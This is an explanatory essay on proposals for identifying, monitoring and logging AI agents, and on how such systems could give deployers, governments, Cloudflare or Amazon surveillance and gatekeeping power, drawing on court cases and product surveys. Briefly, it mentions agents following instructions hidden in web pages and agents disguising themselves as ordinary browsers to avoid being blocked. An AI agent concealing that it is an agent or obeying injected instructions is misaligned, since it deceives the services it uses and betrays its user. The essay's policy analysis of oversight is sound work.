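# Could systems for identifying and logging AI agents concentrate power in companies or states?

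## What the 2024 paper proposed and why it raised a question of power

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests a flight, an agent can book it, pay for it and add it to a calendar. As people delegate more to agents, others have reason to ask whether they are dealing with an agent, whose agent it is and what it has done. Researchers have proposed identifiers, which mark a request or message as the work of an agent, and logs, which record what the agent did. These could help investigators trace a fraud or a malfunction, but they could also give a few companies or governments a detailed view of people's lives and a say over whose agents may shop or bank.

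Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposed several such measures and warned of both dangers. The paper appeared in January 2024, and its twelve authors presented it that June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They use "visibility" to mean information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. This differs from explaining a model's inner workings, since a regulator could have a complete list of an agent's purchases without knowing how the model behind it chose them.

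### The problem and the parties

An AI agent may take several consequential steps before anyone reviews them, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for advice reads the answer before acting on it. An agent may also do work that its user lacks the skill to check. Chan and colleagues see several risks in this. Criminals could automate work that now requires experts, and institutions could come to depend on agents for legal, financial or public services. Some harms would be gradual and spread thinly. For example, bias in a hiring agent might show only when someone compares many firms that use it. Agents could also trigger harmful reactions in one another, as trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash", or create further agents that nobody remembers to switch off. Testing before release catches only some of these problems, because users and companies later connect agents to new tools and give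 them new instructions.

The authors treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when its user has to specify less, its behaviour is more goal-directed, it affects the world more directly and it can pursue its goal for longer. An image classifier has very little agency, while a language model that can browse the web, run code and send email has a good deal.

An agent's user gives it instructions, and its deployer is the organisation that runs it and serves it to users. Often the deployer also developed the system, though Microsoft, for example, has deployed OpenAI's models in its own products. The compute provider supplies the hardware or cloud service on which the agent runs, and service providers operate the websites, banks and tools that the agent uses. Chan and colleagues concentrate on deployers because a company that runs an agent can already see all its inputs and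 outputs, which is also the starting point for much of the later worry about power.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a mark on an AI agent's outputs or requests that shows an agent is acting, and sometimes which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a bank's software. Its designer has to choose which outputs carry the mark, who can read it and how specific it is. An identifier unique to one agent may need cryptography so that others can verify where the agent came from.

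An identifier can also lead to an "agent card", a file with more information. The card may describe the underlying system, such as its test results and past incidents, and the particular agent, such as its goal, its permissions and the tools it can use. It may also name the user, the developers and the compute provider. The paper's longest list of possible contents includes any humans the agent has interacted with, so a full card could hold data on people who never chose to use an agent. In one example from the paper, a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, matches the identifier in the transactions to a card, and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

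Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, usually with software, and flagging or blocking some of them. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. In a short summary of the paper, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan suggests that payments above a set amount could go back to the user for review.

Activity logs are stored records of some of an agent's inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues distinguish logging from monitoring, which can be done without storing records. For example, a messaging app's filter can delete an abusive message immediately without anyone keeping a copy of the conversation. Some cloud companies were already offering language models to business customers with checks for abuse but no logging, although Google still kept logs for 72 hours under what it described as "no logging".

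The distinction matters for power because monitoring lets a company interfere now but leaves little to search later if nothing is stored. Logging doesn't interfere with anything, but it lets people ask questions long afterwards that nobody had in mind at the time. The paper's aims are also a reason to keep bigger logs. Investigators may need records that outlast the agent to find slow harms, and they may need to combine the logs of many agents to find harms that arise between them.

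### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Ana, who has just learned she has diabetes, tells her agent to find a glucose meter for under $60 and have it delivered by Friday.

Her instruction goes first to the deployer. The deployer can see what she typed, every shop the agent visits, what the shops send back and which meter the agent picks. It can log all of this or none of it. It can also pause or refuse the purchase. Ana can stop it too if the deployer gives her the chance, but products differ in whether they do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for the user's approval at checkout, whereas Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, carried on by itself once it had started.

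If the deployer rents its machines from a cloud company, that company knows how much computing the deployer uses and may be able to infer more. The cloud company would have difficulty identifying and blocking Ana's order, but it could cut off the deployer and therefore all its users.

Next the agent contacts the shop. The shop sees the meter, Ana's name and address, and the identifier if there is one, but not her conversation with the agent or the rival shops the agent looked at first. It can turn the agent away because the request carries no identifier, because the agent card lacks some security guarantee, or because the shop deals only with agents from certain deployers. Without an identifier, the shop may not know it is dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents they studied disclosed themselves by default, and six presented themselves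 to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a site could check where they came from.

The bank comes last. It knows who Ana is, how much she is paying and to whom. An identifier on the payment would also show that an agent started it. The bank would not normally learn what she bought. It can decline the payment, ask her to confirm it, or refuse every agent that lacks an identifier from a deployer the bank trusts.

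A government has no role in this chain by default, but it could demand the deployer's log, and a unique identifier would make it easier to link that log to the shop's and the bank's records. The government could also order shops and banks to refuse certain agents.

### Two kinds of power

Surveillance power is the ability to learn what people do from the records of their agents. Gatekeeping power is the ability to decide which agents may use a service, or on what terms. Chan and colleagues warn of both, but different parties can hold the two powers.

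The deployer in the example has a great deal of surveillance power, since it knows about the diabetes. It can hold back its own agent, but it cannot make the shop accept that agent or control anyone else's. The bank can shut out whole classes of agents but sees little of what each one does. The two kinds of power could be separated further. If an organisation inspected deployers and published a list of approved ones, and every shop and bank followed it, that organisation would decide whose agents could trade without ever seeing a purchase. A security agency with a copy of the deployer's logs could read everything but turn nobody away, and Ana might never find out.

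Reducing one does not reduce the other, either. If Ana ran the agent on her own computer, with a model she had downloaded, no deployer would hold a record of her shopping. The shop and the bank would then be the main places where anyone could insist on an identifier. Chan and colleagues propose using them to enforce identification on agents that bypass deployers, and they recognise that people could end up with no practical choice but to use an approved deployer's agent.

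So a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other, or make it worse. A rule that deployers must delete logs after three days would protect Ana's privacy but leave the list of approved deployers as powerful as before. A rule that shops must admit any agent with a good record would weaken the list, but somebody would have to keep the record. Unique identifiers make exclusion milder but tracking easier. With them, a bank can block one misbehaving agent without blocking the deployer's other customers, but a shop and a bank can also recognise the same agent from one transaction to the next.

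### How visibility could limit power

Companies that run agents will gain power whether or not anyone logs what the agents do, and Chan and colleagues argue for visibility partly because outsiders need a way to see that power. If public services or essential infrastructure come to depend on agents, the companies that provide access to them will hold substantial power over everyone else. Society should at least know how extensive that dependence is. There may also be gaps in the oversight of a company whose agents give both financial and legal help, because each regulator covers only one field.

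A second concern is that agents could quietly favour their developers, much as large online platforms have favoured their own products. Ana's agent might steer her to a shop that pays the deployer a commission. She would have little chance of noticing, because the meter works and the price is under $60. The pattern would be visible only across thousands of purchases. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, one of the 2024 paper's twelve authors, observes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that companies that have invested heavily in agents may expect the agents to serve their commercial interests to some degree. He also describes a bargain in which the buyer's agent and the seller's agent both belong to one company. He leaves open whose interests should come first, but argues that nobody can deal with such conflicts without being able to see how companies build and operate their agents.

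Chan and colleagues cite older practices in support, including company audits and freedom of information requests. In those cases, information flows from people who hold power to the people they are supposed to serve, as from managers to shareholders or from officials to citizens. In Ana's purchase, most of it flows the other way. A log that only the deployer can read does not limit the deployer's power. Whether visibility limits power therefore depends heavily on who can see whose conduct.

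The agent index is a modest test of whether concentrated power can be detected without activity logs. Using public documents and correspondence with developers, Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, and they inferred that power over the field was concentrated. The 2024 paper's proposals were meant to reveal this kind of dependence. The method has limits, since the researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, and developers sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Catching an agent that favours its maker would also require data on what agents recommend and buy. Statistics over many purchases might be enough, in which case nobody outside the deployer would have to open Ana's file.

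Chan and colleagues concede that people harmed by agents may lack the power to do anything about it, however good the information is. Kolt similarly points out that monitoring identifies problems but does not by itself punish or prevent them.

### What the authors recommended

Chan and colleagues presented the measures as "an array of options" of varying intrusiveness and left open how far they should be compulsory. In both the introduction and the conclusion, they say they are not advocating immediate implementation and call for more work on the measures and on ways to reduce their harms. They would still tie the amount of data collected to the risk, so that an agent trading on financial markets might face monitoring at least as strict as a human trader does. They would also restrict access to the records, and they suggest voluntary standards as a starting point, perhaps with free certification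 on the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites.

At the time of the 2024 paper, agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks, and Chan gave calendar entries and basic web searches as examples of what agents could do. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. They also report that, over a four-week period, 17.3% of people who used OpenAI's tools through an organisation used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40% of respondents from large organisations in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier.

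## Who could watch people through their agents

Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over enough of what people do, information about the agents may be "tantamount to information about the users", and deployers or governments could abuse it to monitor people's private lives. For that to happen, agents would have to act for people in many parts of life, and their records would have to describe those people. A few companies would have to be able to see the records, and governments would need a way to obtain them.

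### What an agent's records reveal

Most people have not yet handed much of their lives over to agents, so an agent's log would probably contain little about them. Very few of the personal users in Johnston and colleagues' data used Codex, although Codex is a coding and office agent, and its use is a poor guide to how much people use agents for shopping or travel.

A few errands can reveal a lot, however. *AI Agents and Memory*, from the think tank New America, describes an agent that renews a driving licence. The agent might need the user's calendar, medical records and bank statements to book a test and apply for a disability permit or a reduced fee. Separate companies usually hold those records, and the agent brings them together. Encrypted messaging apps keep outsiders from reading conversations, but an agent can also get around that protection, because it has to read the messages in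 plain text to summarise them. New America predicts that future agents will infer things users never told them, for instance that someone spends more impulsively when her calendar is overbooked.

An agent's records can also mislead people about what its user wanted. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, describe a May 2024 workshop where participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington. It reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Anyone who later read only the agent's actions could have concluded that the participants wanted that book. Agents have improved since then, but they can still make mistakes or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, and the user may then have to explain something she never asked the agent to do.

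### Deployers, and ways around them

Chan and colleagues argue that agents could be easier to monitor than people because a deployer has a full view of its agents. Someone who does her own shopping, banking and correspondence leaves traces with many companies, but if an agent does these things for her, its deployer can see all of them.

The deployer does not have to keep what it sees. By late 2024, many language-model companies offered business clients no-logging contracts, according to Toner and colleagues. Without logs, a thief or an investigator who arrives a year later has nothing to search. But the text still passes through the company's machines, and the company could start recording it if it changed its policy or a court ordered it to. These contracts are also mostly for businesses, so they wouldn't help Ana, the shopper with diabetes. And an agent that remembers her preferences has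 to store them somewhere. It could keep them on her phone. Toner and colleagues mention Apple, which keeps user data mainly on the device, where the company can't access it.

If she ran the whole agent on her own computer, there would be no deployer to watch her, but the shop and the bank would still have their records. In 2024 Chan and colleagues expected a substantial share of agent activity to go through deployers, because they were more convenient and the only way to use the most capable models. The argument about deployers is therefore strong for people who use hosted agents but weak for the minority who run their own.

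### Oversight by compute providers

Some people will run agents on rented machines without using a deployer. Chan and colleagues propose to reach the largest of these operations through the compute provider. Someone who runs a vast number of agents could do a lot of harm and needs a lot of computing power, which is often cheaper to rent than to buy. The provider can notice such heavy use, and if it can also tell that agents are causing it, it could ask the customer for proof that identifiers, monitoring or logs are in place.

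How much a provider could learn about people depends largely on how it detects fleets of agents. Measuring how many processors a customer uses reveals little about anyone's life. But distinguishing a fleet of agents from, say, a film studio's video processing may take closer inspection, and the closer the provider looks, the more it can infer. The authors warn that because a handful of companies dominate the market, monitoring those companies' customers would be equivalent to monitoring much of society. They also fear that attackers could steal the information if a provider's security were lax.

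That warning applies to a provider that inspects what its customers are computing, but much less to one that only measures usage and asks its biggest customers for a certificate. The second kind of provider would learn nothing about glucose meters. There are technical ways to limit a provider to the second approach. Toner and colleagues recommend processing sensitive data, where feasible, in "trusted execution environments", which are sealed areas of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside.

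### Tracking without a name

Shops and websites could also track people through agent identifiers. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID need not name the user, but they point out that outsiders could still record where it turns up, "just as cookies can track user activity across websites".

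Suppose Ana's agent shows the same ID to a pharmacy, an insurer and the shop that sells the meter. If the three pool their records, they can tell that one customer visited all of them and guess why. The shop needs Ana's name to deliver the parcel, and once it shares that name, all three can link the visits to her. Shops can already link many purchases through accounts and card numbers, so the ID would add the most information where Ana now browses anonymously.

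How long an ID lasts makes a large difference. A new ID for every session would keep each trail short. But the proposal tentatively suggests that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reopens it, and that an agent's ID should link to the IDs of any agents it creates. Both features would join trails together. There are good reasons for them. In one of the proposal's examples, an agent creates helpers to make scam phone calls, and police use the links to find the person behind them. The same links would also make it easier to follow a law-abiding user.

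The deployer may also keep a database that matches IDs to user accounts. A thief could steal it, and an overreaching government could force the deployer to reveal who was using a particular system. Chan and colleagues expect pressure to attach more information to IDs over time, because some of it will help predict fraud. Sites might then rank users and wrongly turn some away.

### When a court wants the logs

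Governments can already demand this kind of record. Toner and colleagues note that online platforms generally have to share user data, including private conversations, with law enforcement in certain circumstances. A lawsuit over ChatGPT has shown that private companies can also obtain such records through the courts. Those records are chatbot conversations rather than agent logs, but deployers hold both in much the same way.

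The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. The newspaper and other publishers wanted users' conversations to show that ChatGPT reproduced their work. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not told her whether it would do this without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

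OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and lost. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright. This made deletion a reason to preserve chats, though most people would regard deleting a conversation as ordinary privacy.

The order to save new chats applied for about four and a half months, ending on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers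 had listed, wherever the users were.

Meanwhile the two sides were arguing over a sample of conversations. OpenAI (2025) says in its objection to the judge's orders that the publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. The law firm Anderson Kill describes the 20 million as consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding temporary, deleted and enterprise chats. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

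In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. In July the publishers, filing jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had kept deleting logs after the preservation order and had misled the court about its ability to search them. In early November the publishers were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

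### Collecting less

Chan and colleagues propose several safeguards, starting with collecting information in proportion to risk. If a deployer keeps no log of low-risk errands, nobody can demand one. But "risk" here mostly means danger to other people, while privacy depends on how sensitive the information is for the user. Buying a glucose meter, for example, endangers nobody but can reveal a health condition. New America proposes safeguards closer to Ana's needs, with short default retention periods for health and financial data and a mode without memory for settings such as medicine and law. Even a short retention period might not have helped in the OpenAI case, because the court suspended deletion.

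The European Union's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The company that supplies such a system, which the Act calls the "provider", must keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19). The organisation that uses the system, the "deployer", has the same duty for the logs it controls (Article 26). A regulator can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request. The Act leaves the maximum retention period largely to other law, chiefly data protection law.

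An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that buys household goods would not. The Act therefore has no general requirement to log people's errands, though it would limit no-logging contracts in fields such as hiring. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

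### Limiting who can read the records

Once records exist, Chan and colleagues would limit how many of them each party can see and in how much detail. Aggregated figures are the safest form. They can be protected with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a statistic to largely hide the effect of any one person's record. A regulator could use such figures to learn how often agents recommend their maker's products, but not to find a particular fraudster. The publishers could not use them to show that ChatGPT had copied a particular article.

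De-identified records allow closer study but protect people less. OpenAI told the court that its process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove private facts about someone's finances, immigration status or journalistic work. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the limitation is real, and it would probably be worse for agents, whose logs may contain a home address, an itinerary and appointments. Heavier redaction can make records less useful. The News Plaintiffs complain that OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million chats that they became "unusable". Whether or not that is true, a company has a conflict of interest when it redacts evidence against itself.

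OpenAI's rejected search proposal shows how much a limit on quantity can exclude. OpenAI cites the publishers' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. Wang decided that the other conversations mattered too, because they showed what else people did with ChatGPT, which bore on OpenAI's defence. A search limit works well when someone knows what to look for. It works much less well for questions about everybody, such as whether agents cause slow, widespread harms, because investigators of those harms also need to know what ordinary use looks like and could make the same argument.

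For identifiable records, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring the requester to show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. This would stop a curious official or company employee from browsing. A federal judge is about as strong an adjudicator as there is, and Wang did consider privacy. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she relied on the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, on de-identification, and on a court order restricting use of the material.

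Yet the users had no chance to object. OpenAI argued on their behalf, but it was also defending itself. Stein reasoned that users had voluntarily disclosed their chats to OpenAI, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026). The same could be said of almost anything a person does through a hosted agent. When OpenAI requested logs from the Times's own AI tool, Wang refused, finding them neither relevant nor proportionate, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025). The legal questions were different, so this does not prove a double standard, but the Times, unlike the ChatGPT users, had lawyers in court to make its case.

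A data trust might fill that gap. Chan and colleagues mention trusts and other schemes in which users, or representatives accountable to them, decide how others may use their data. A trustee could have argued for the narrower search, but could not have defied a court order. A trust that held the logs of many deployers would also be a tempting target. Leaving the records with each user would make mass collection much harder, but it would also let scammers control the evidence against them.

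The paper also suggests greater openness about government requests for data held by compute providers. Published figures would let voters and legislators see whether these requests were increasing, but only after the government had the data. Figures on government requests would also have left out the largest disclosures in the OpenAI case, because newspapers and authors requested those.

### What the deployer can still see

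All these access rules restrict outsiders, but the deployer can still look at its own users' activity, which is sometimes useful. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI said the Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

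These were also chatbot accounts, and the story comes from OpenAI itself. It is still good evidence that a deployer can uncover abuse that is hard to recognise from outside, since an editor who receives one article from an invented reporter has little information to judge by. A company that could not examine how people used its service would have found it much harder to make the connection. But to tell invented journalists from real ones, a company may have to look at what both are writing, and a reporter with a confidential source has good reason to object to that.

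## Who could decide which agents get access

A reporter who doesn't want a deployer reading her work can usually switch to another deployer or run an agent herself. She could lose both options under the kind of gatekeeping that *Visibility into AI Agents* warns about. If enough banks, shops and other services refused agents from outside a trusted group of certified deployers, people would feel strong pressure to use those deployers, whether or not they liked them.

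Those deployers might log far more than they need, perhaps because a government insists on it. They might also have "captured" their regulator, so that the officials writing the rules protect the industry instead of its customers. Even well-meaning deployers would serve some people badly. The paper's example is a user who needs an agent that works in a "low-resource" language, one with too little written material for most models to learn it well. A small developer might build one, but her bank may never have heard of that developer. If a few companies already dominate the market, a fault in one company's system would affect even more people.

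The argument depends on many services refusing the same agents. If only one shop turns away unknown agents, Ana can buy her glucose meter elsewhere. The argument also depends on certification being hard to get, and on agents without it having no other way to use those services. But an agent could pass for a person on the shop's ordinary website. Chan and colleagues anticipate this and suggest better tests for disguised agents, or proof of human identity for high-risk actions. Those measures would make the certification requirement harder to evade, but people who don't use agents would have to pass the checks too.

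### How an optional identifier could become unavoidable

Agents without IDs could lose access even if no government or company makes IDs compulsory. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues imagine networks of agents that carry IDs and can therefore check and trust one another. Users may prefer their agents to deal only with others in the network, which would leave agents without IDs "severely disadvantaged". People might then have to accept the risks of IDs to avoid being shut out. The paper compares this to HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became the norm without any central enforcement, partly because browsers began warning people about sites that lacked it.

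An example with invented numbers shows how the pressure grows. A shop receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 are legitimate and 100 are abusive. Some of the legitimate requests start to carry a token, a piece of data showing that somebody has vouched for the sender. Abusers cannot get tokens.

| Legitimate requests with a token | Legitimate requests without one | Abusive requests without one | Abusive share of requests without a token |
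|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 10% | 810 | 100 | 11% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |

The senders without tokens behave as they did before, but the shop has more reason to distrust them because many honest senders have left the group. Suppose an abusive request costs the shop five times as much as a legitimate one earns. The shop then makes more money by blocking everyone without a token once that group sends fewer than five legitimate requests for each abusive one. The ratio starts at nine to one and falls below five to one when about 44% of legitimate requests carry tokens.

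A critic writing in 2026 about PACT, a plan for anonymous web tokens, described a "ratchet effect" in which each site relies slightly more on tokens as they spread. By the time tokens are effectively compulsory, there is no single decision to reverse. The people most likely to suffer are those with nobody to vouch for them, such as internet researchers, archivists and users of unusual browsers. They may account for few of any one online shop's requests, but they could be refused almost everywhere.

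The ratchet could fail for several reasons. Abusers might get tokens too. If 90% of abusive requests also carried one, the abusive share of the requests without tokens would go back to 10%. The critic expects people to farm and resell tokens, but fears that issuers would respond by tying them to approved devices, which would make tokens harder for honest people to get as well. A shop can also use other evidence, such as a customer's order history, instead of treating everyone without a token alike. Adoption may never be wide enough, since only one of the 30 agents in the 2025 index signed its web requests. Needing a token would also matter much less if anyone could get one easily, as website owners can now get HTTPS certificates.

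### How a site checks an agent's signature

Cloudflare runs a service that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. By common estimates, about a fifth of all websites use it. In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed that agents sign their requests cryptographically, using a method now known as Web Bot Auth.

Sites previously relied on weaker evidence. A browser or bot identifies itself in a line of text called a user-agent string, but anyone can fake this, and agents often use the same string as Chrome. Sites can also check the internet address a request comes from, but several companies may share an address, and addresses change.

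If Ana's deployer adopts Web Bot Auth, it creates two linked keys, keeping the private one secret and publishing the public one in an online directory. When Ana's agent contacts a shop, the deployer's software uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the shop's domain name, the directory's address, and the signature's start and expiry times. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, checks the signature with the public key from the directory. A thief who copied the signature couldn't use it at a different shop, or at the same shop after it expired, which happens after five minutes in Cloudflare's sample code.

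A valid signature proves that the sender of a request holds the deployer's private key. It doesn't identify Ana or show that the agent is safe or competent. Cloudflare has no exclusive role in the method, because any deployer can create keys and any site can check signatures on its own servers. The site still has to decide whose keys to trust, and that decision can give rise to gatekeeping power.

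### Who decides what counts as a signed agent

In August 2025 Cloudflare began keeping a list of "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* sets out three conditions for joining it. End users, rather than a company, must generally direct the agent. The platform it runs on must sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare must be able to validate the signatures. The agent must also comply with Cloudflare's signed agent policy. Deployers apply through a form on Cloudflare's website. Cloudflare therefore acts as a vouching party, checking agents and vouching for them to sites.

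Cloudflare named ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser in the first group. It also said large customers would soon be able to set a single rule for all signed agents. A site owner could then admit every agent on the list without studying any of them, which is convenient but makes a place on the list more valuable.

The critic of PACT argues that in such schemes a few companies decide who is legitimate, while the people they turn away have no say. The critic also points out that Cloudflare now hosts and manages agents, which gives it a commercial interest in the decision. On the day Cloudflare launched its signed agents category, it included Browser Rendering, a remote browser for agents that it sells. Browserbase and Anchor Browser sell similar products, so Cloudflare was setting the conditions for its own competitors. Lee describes how to apply but mentions no way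 to appeal a rejection.

Some evidence points the other way. Cloudflare did admit those two competitors, and the list was not confined to large deployers, since it included Goose, an open-source tool designed to run on the user's own machine. Anyone can look up the listed agents and see their traffic patterns, which makes favouritism easier to spot. Cloudflare also gives its own product, Browser Rendering, a bot score of 1, which marks its traffic as automated rather than human.

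In the May post, before it introduced signed agents, Cloudflare described signatures as a clearer signal "for site owners to decide what traffic to permit". It also said bots should have a public, standard way to identify themselves, whichever provider they choose. It is developing the method through the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open standards body.

This answers the objection to signatures better than it does the objection to the list. A site owner who dislikes Cloudflare's choices can check keys independently, but a small shop is unlikely to investigate every deployer whose agent visits. If most sites accept Cloudflare's ready-made category, the company will have considerable influence over access without ordering anyone to block an agent. That influence would shrink if sites could easily switch to another list, or if unsigned agents could still get in.

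### Amazon v. Perplexity

Agents identify themselves to gain access in Cloudflare's system, but in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, Perplexity's agent had reason to hide that it was an agent because Amazon wanted to keep it out.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Comet's agent shopped there anyway. In October 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter accusing it of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November. The dispute was mainly about Comet not sending a user-agent string to show that an agent was active. Amazon could have used such a string to block the agent.

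Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026). An agent that followed the terms could look at a glucose meter but couldn't log in to Ana's account to order it. Amazon was also turning away agents that identified themselves. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the agent ChatGPT uses to fetch live information from websites.

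Amazon has some good arguments. In its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, it says identification is necessary to protect customers and their data, and compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity replied that an agent inherits its user's permissions, and called Amazon's rule gatekeeping, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Critics also note that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Diners still have plenty of alternatives when a restaurant refuses one delivery app, but a dominant shop that admits only its own assistant can affect which assistants people use at all.

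In March 2026 a district judge, who had described the case as close, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store. The appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, writing for the three judges, focused on how Perplexity's Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the agent as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law or its Californian equivalent. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

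The decision does not give agents a general right to shop without identifying themselves. Smith limited it to the facts of the case and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning may not cover an agent that runs in its deployer's cloud, because the deployer's own machines then contact the shop. If it doesn't, an agent in the user's browser would have more legal protection than many of the hosted agents that Web Bot Auth was designed for.

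Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

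Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the previous evening. Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse could not see passwords, and had declined to remove Amazon from the service.

The block shows that a shop can sometimes detect and exclude an agent that carries no identifier. Amazon had also blocked Comet for a time, but its employees had spent many hours building tools to do it. An identifier would make exclusion easier and more reliable. The Muse case also complicates the argument about certified deployers, which predicts that large deployers will gain power as services turn away everyone else. Meta is one of the largest deployers, and Amazon still excluded its agent, so at least in this case the shop held the power.

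### Four ways to soften the gate

Chan and colleagues propose starting with voluntary standards to learn where identifiers are useful before anyone writes them into law. This avoids locking in a bad design. However, a standard that deployers adopt voluntarily can still become unavoidable for users, as in the token example. Chan and colleagues also expect the experience to help with later "codification", so the voluntary stage may be temporary. Much depends on whether people who run their own agents can get identifiers without going through a deployer.

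Their next proposal is to require identifiers only where the stakes are high, such as on scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, or only from larger businesses that use agents. *IDs for AI Systems* adds large financial transactions and services that let an agent contact people. Ana's $60 purchase would fall below any sensible financial threshold. A narrow requirement would also slow the spread of identifier requirements to other sites, because most traffic there would still arrive without a token and a site would learn little from a missing one. But services that let an agent contact people could include most email and messaging. And a limit on what governments require would not stop private companies from demanding more, as Amazon has done in its conditions of use.

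Chan and colleagues also suggest that courts consider compliance when deciding how far people are liable for harm done by agents they run themselves. A service would admit an agent without an identifier, but the agent's user could face greater liability if something went wrong. They compare this to American health privacy rules, under which regulators can reduce fines for organisations that followed recognised practices. The proposal would replace a ban with a financial incentive, and a careful user could decide that her privacy was worth the extra risk. It does little about deliberate fraud, because the victim first has to find the fraudster, which is harder without an identifier. Services might also keep refusing agents without identifiers if they had to bear the losses themselves, so the rule would work best where the law made the user pay.

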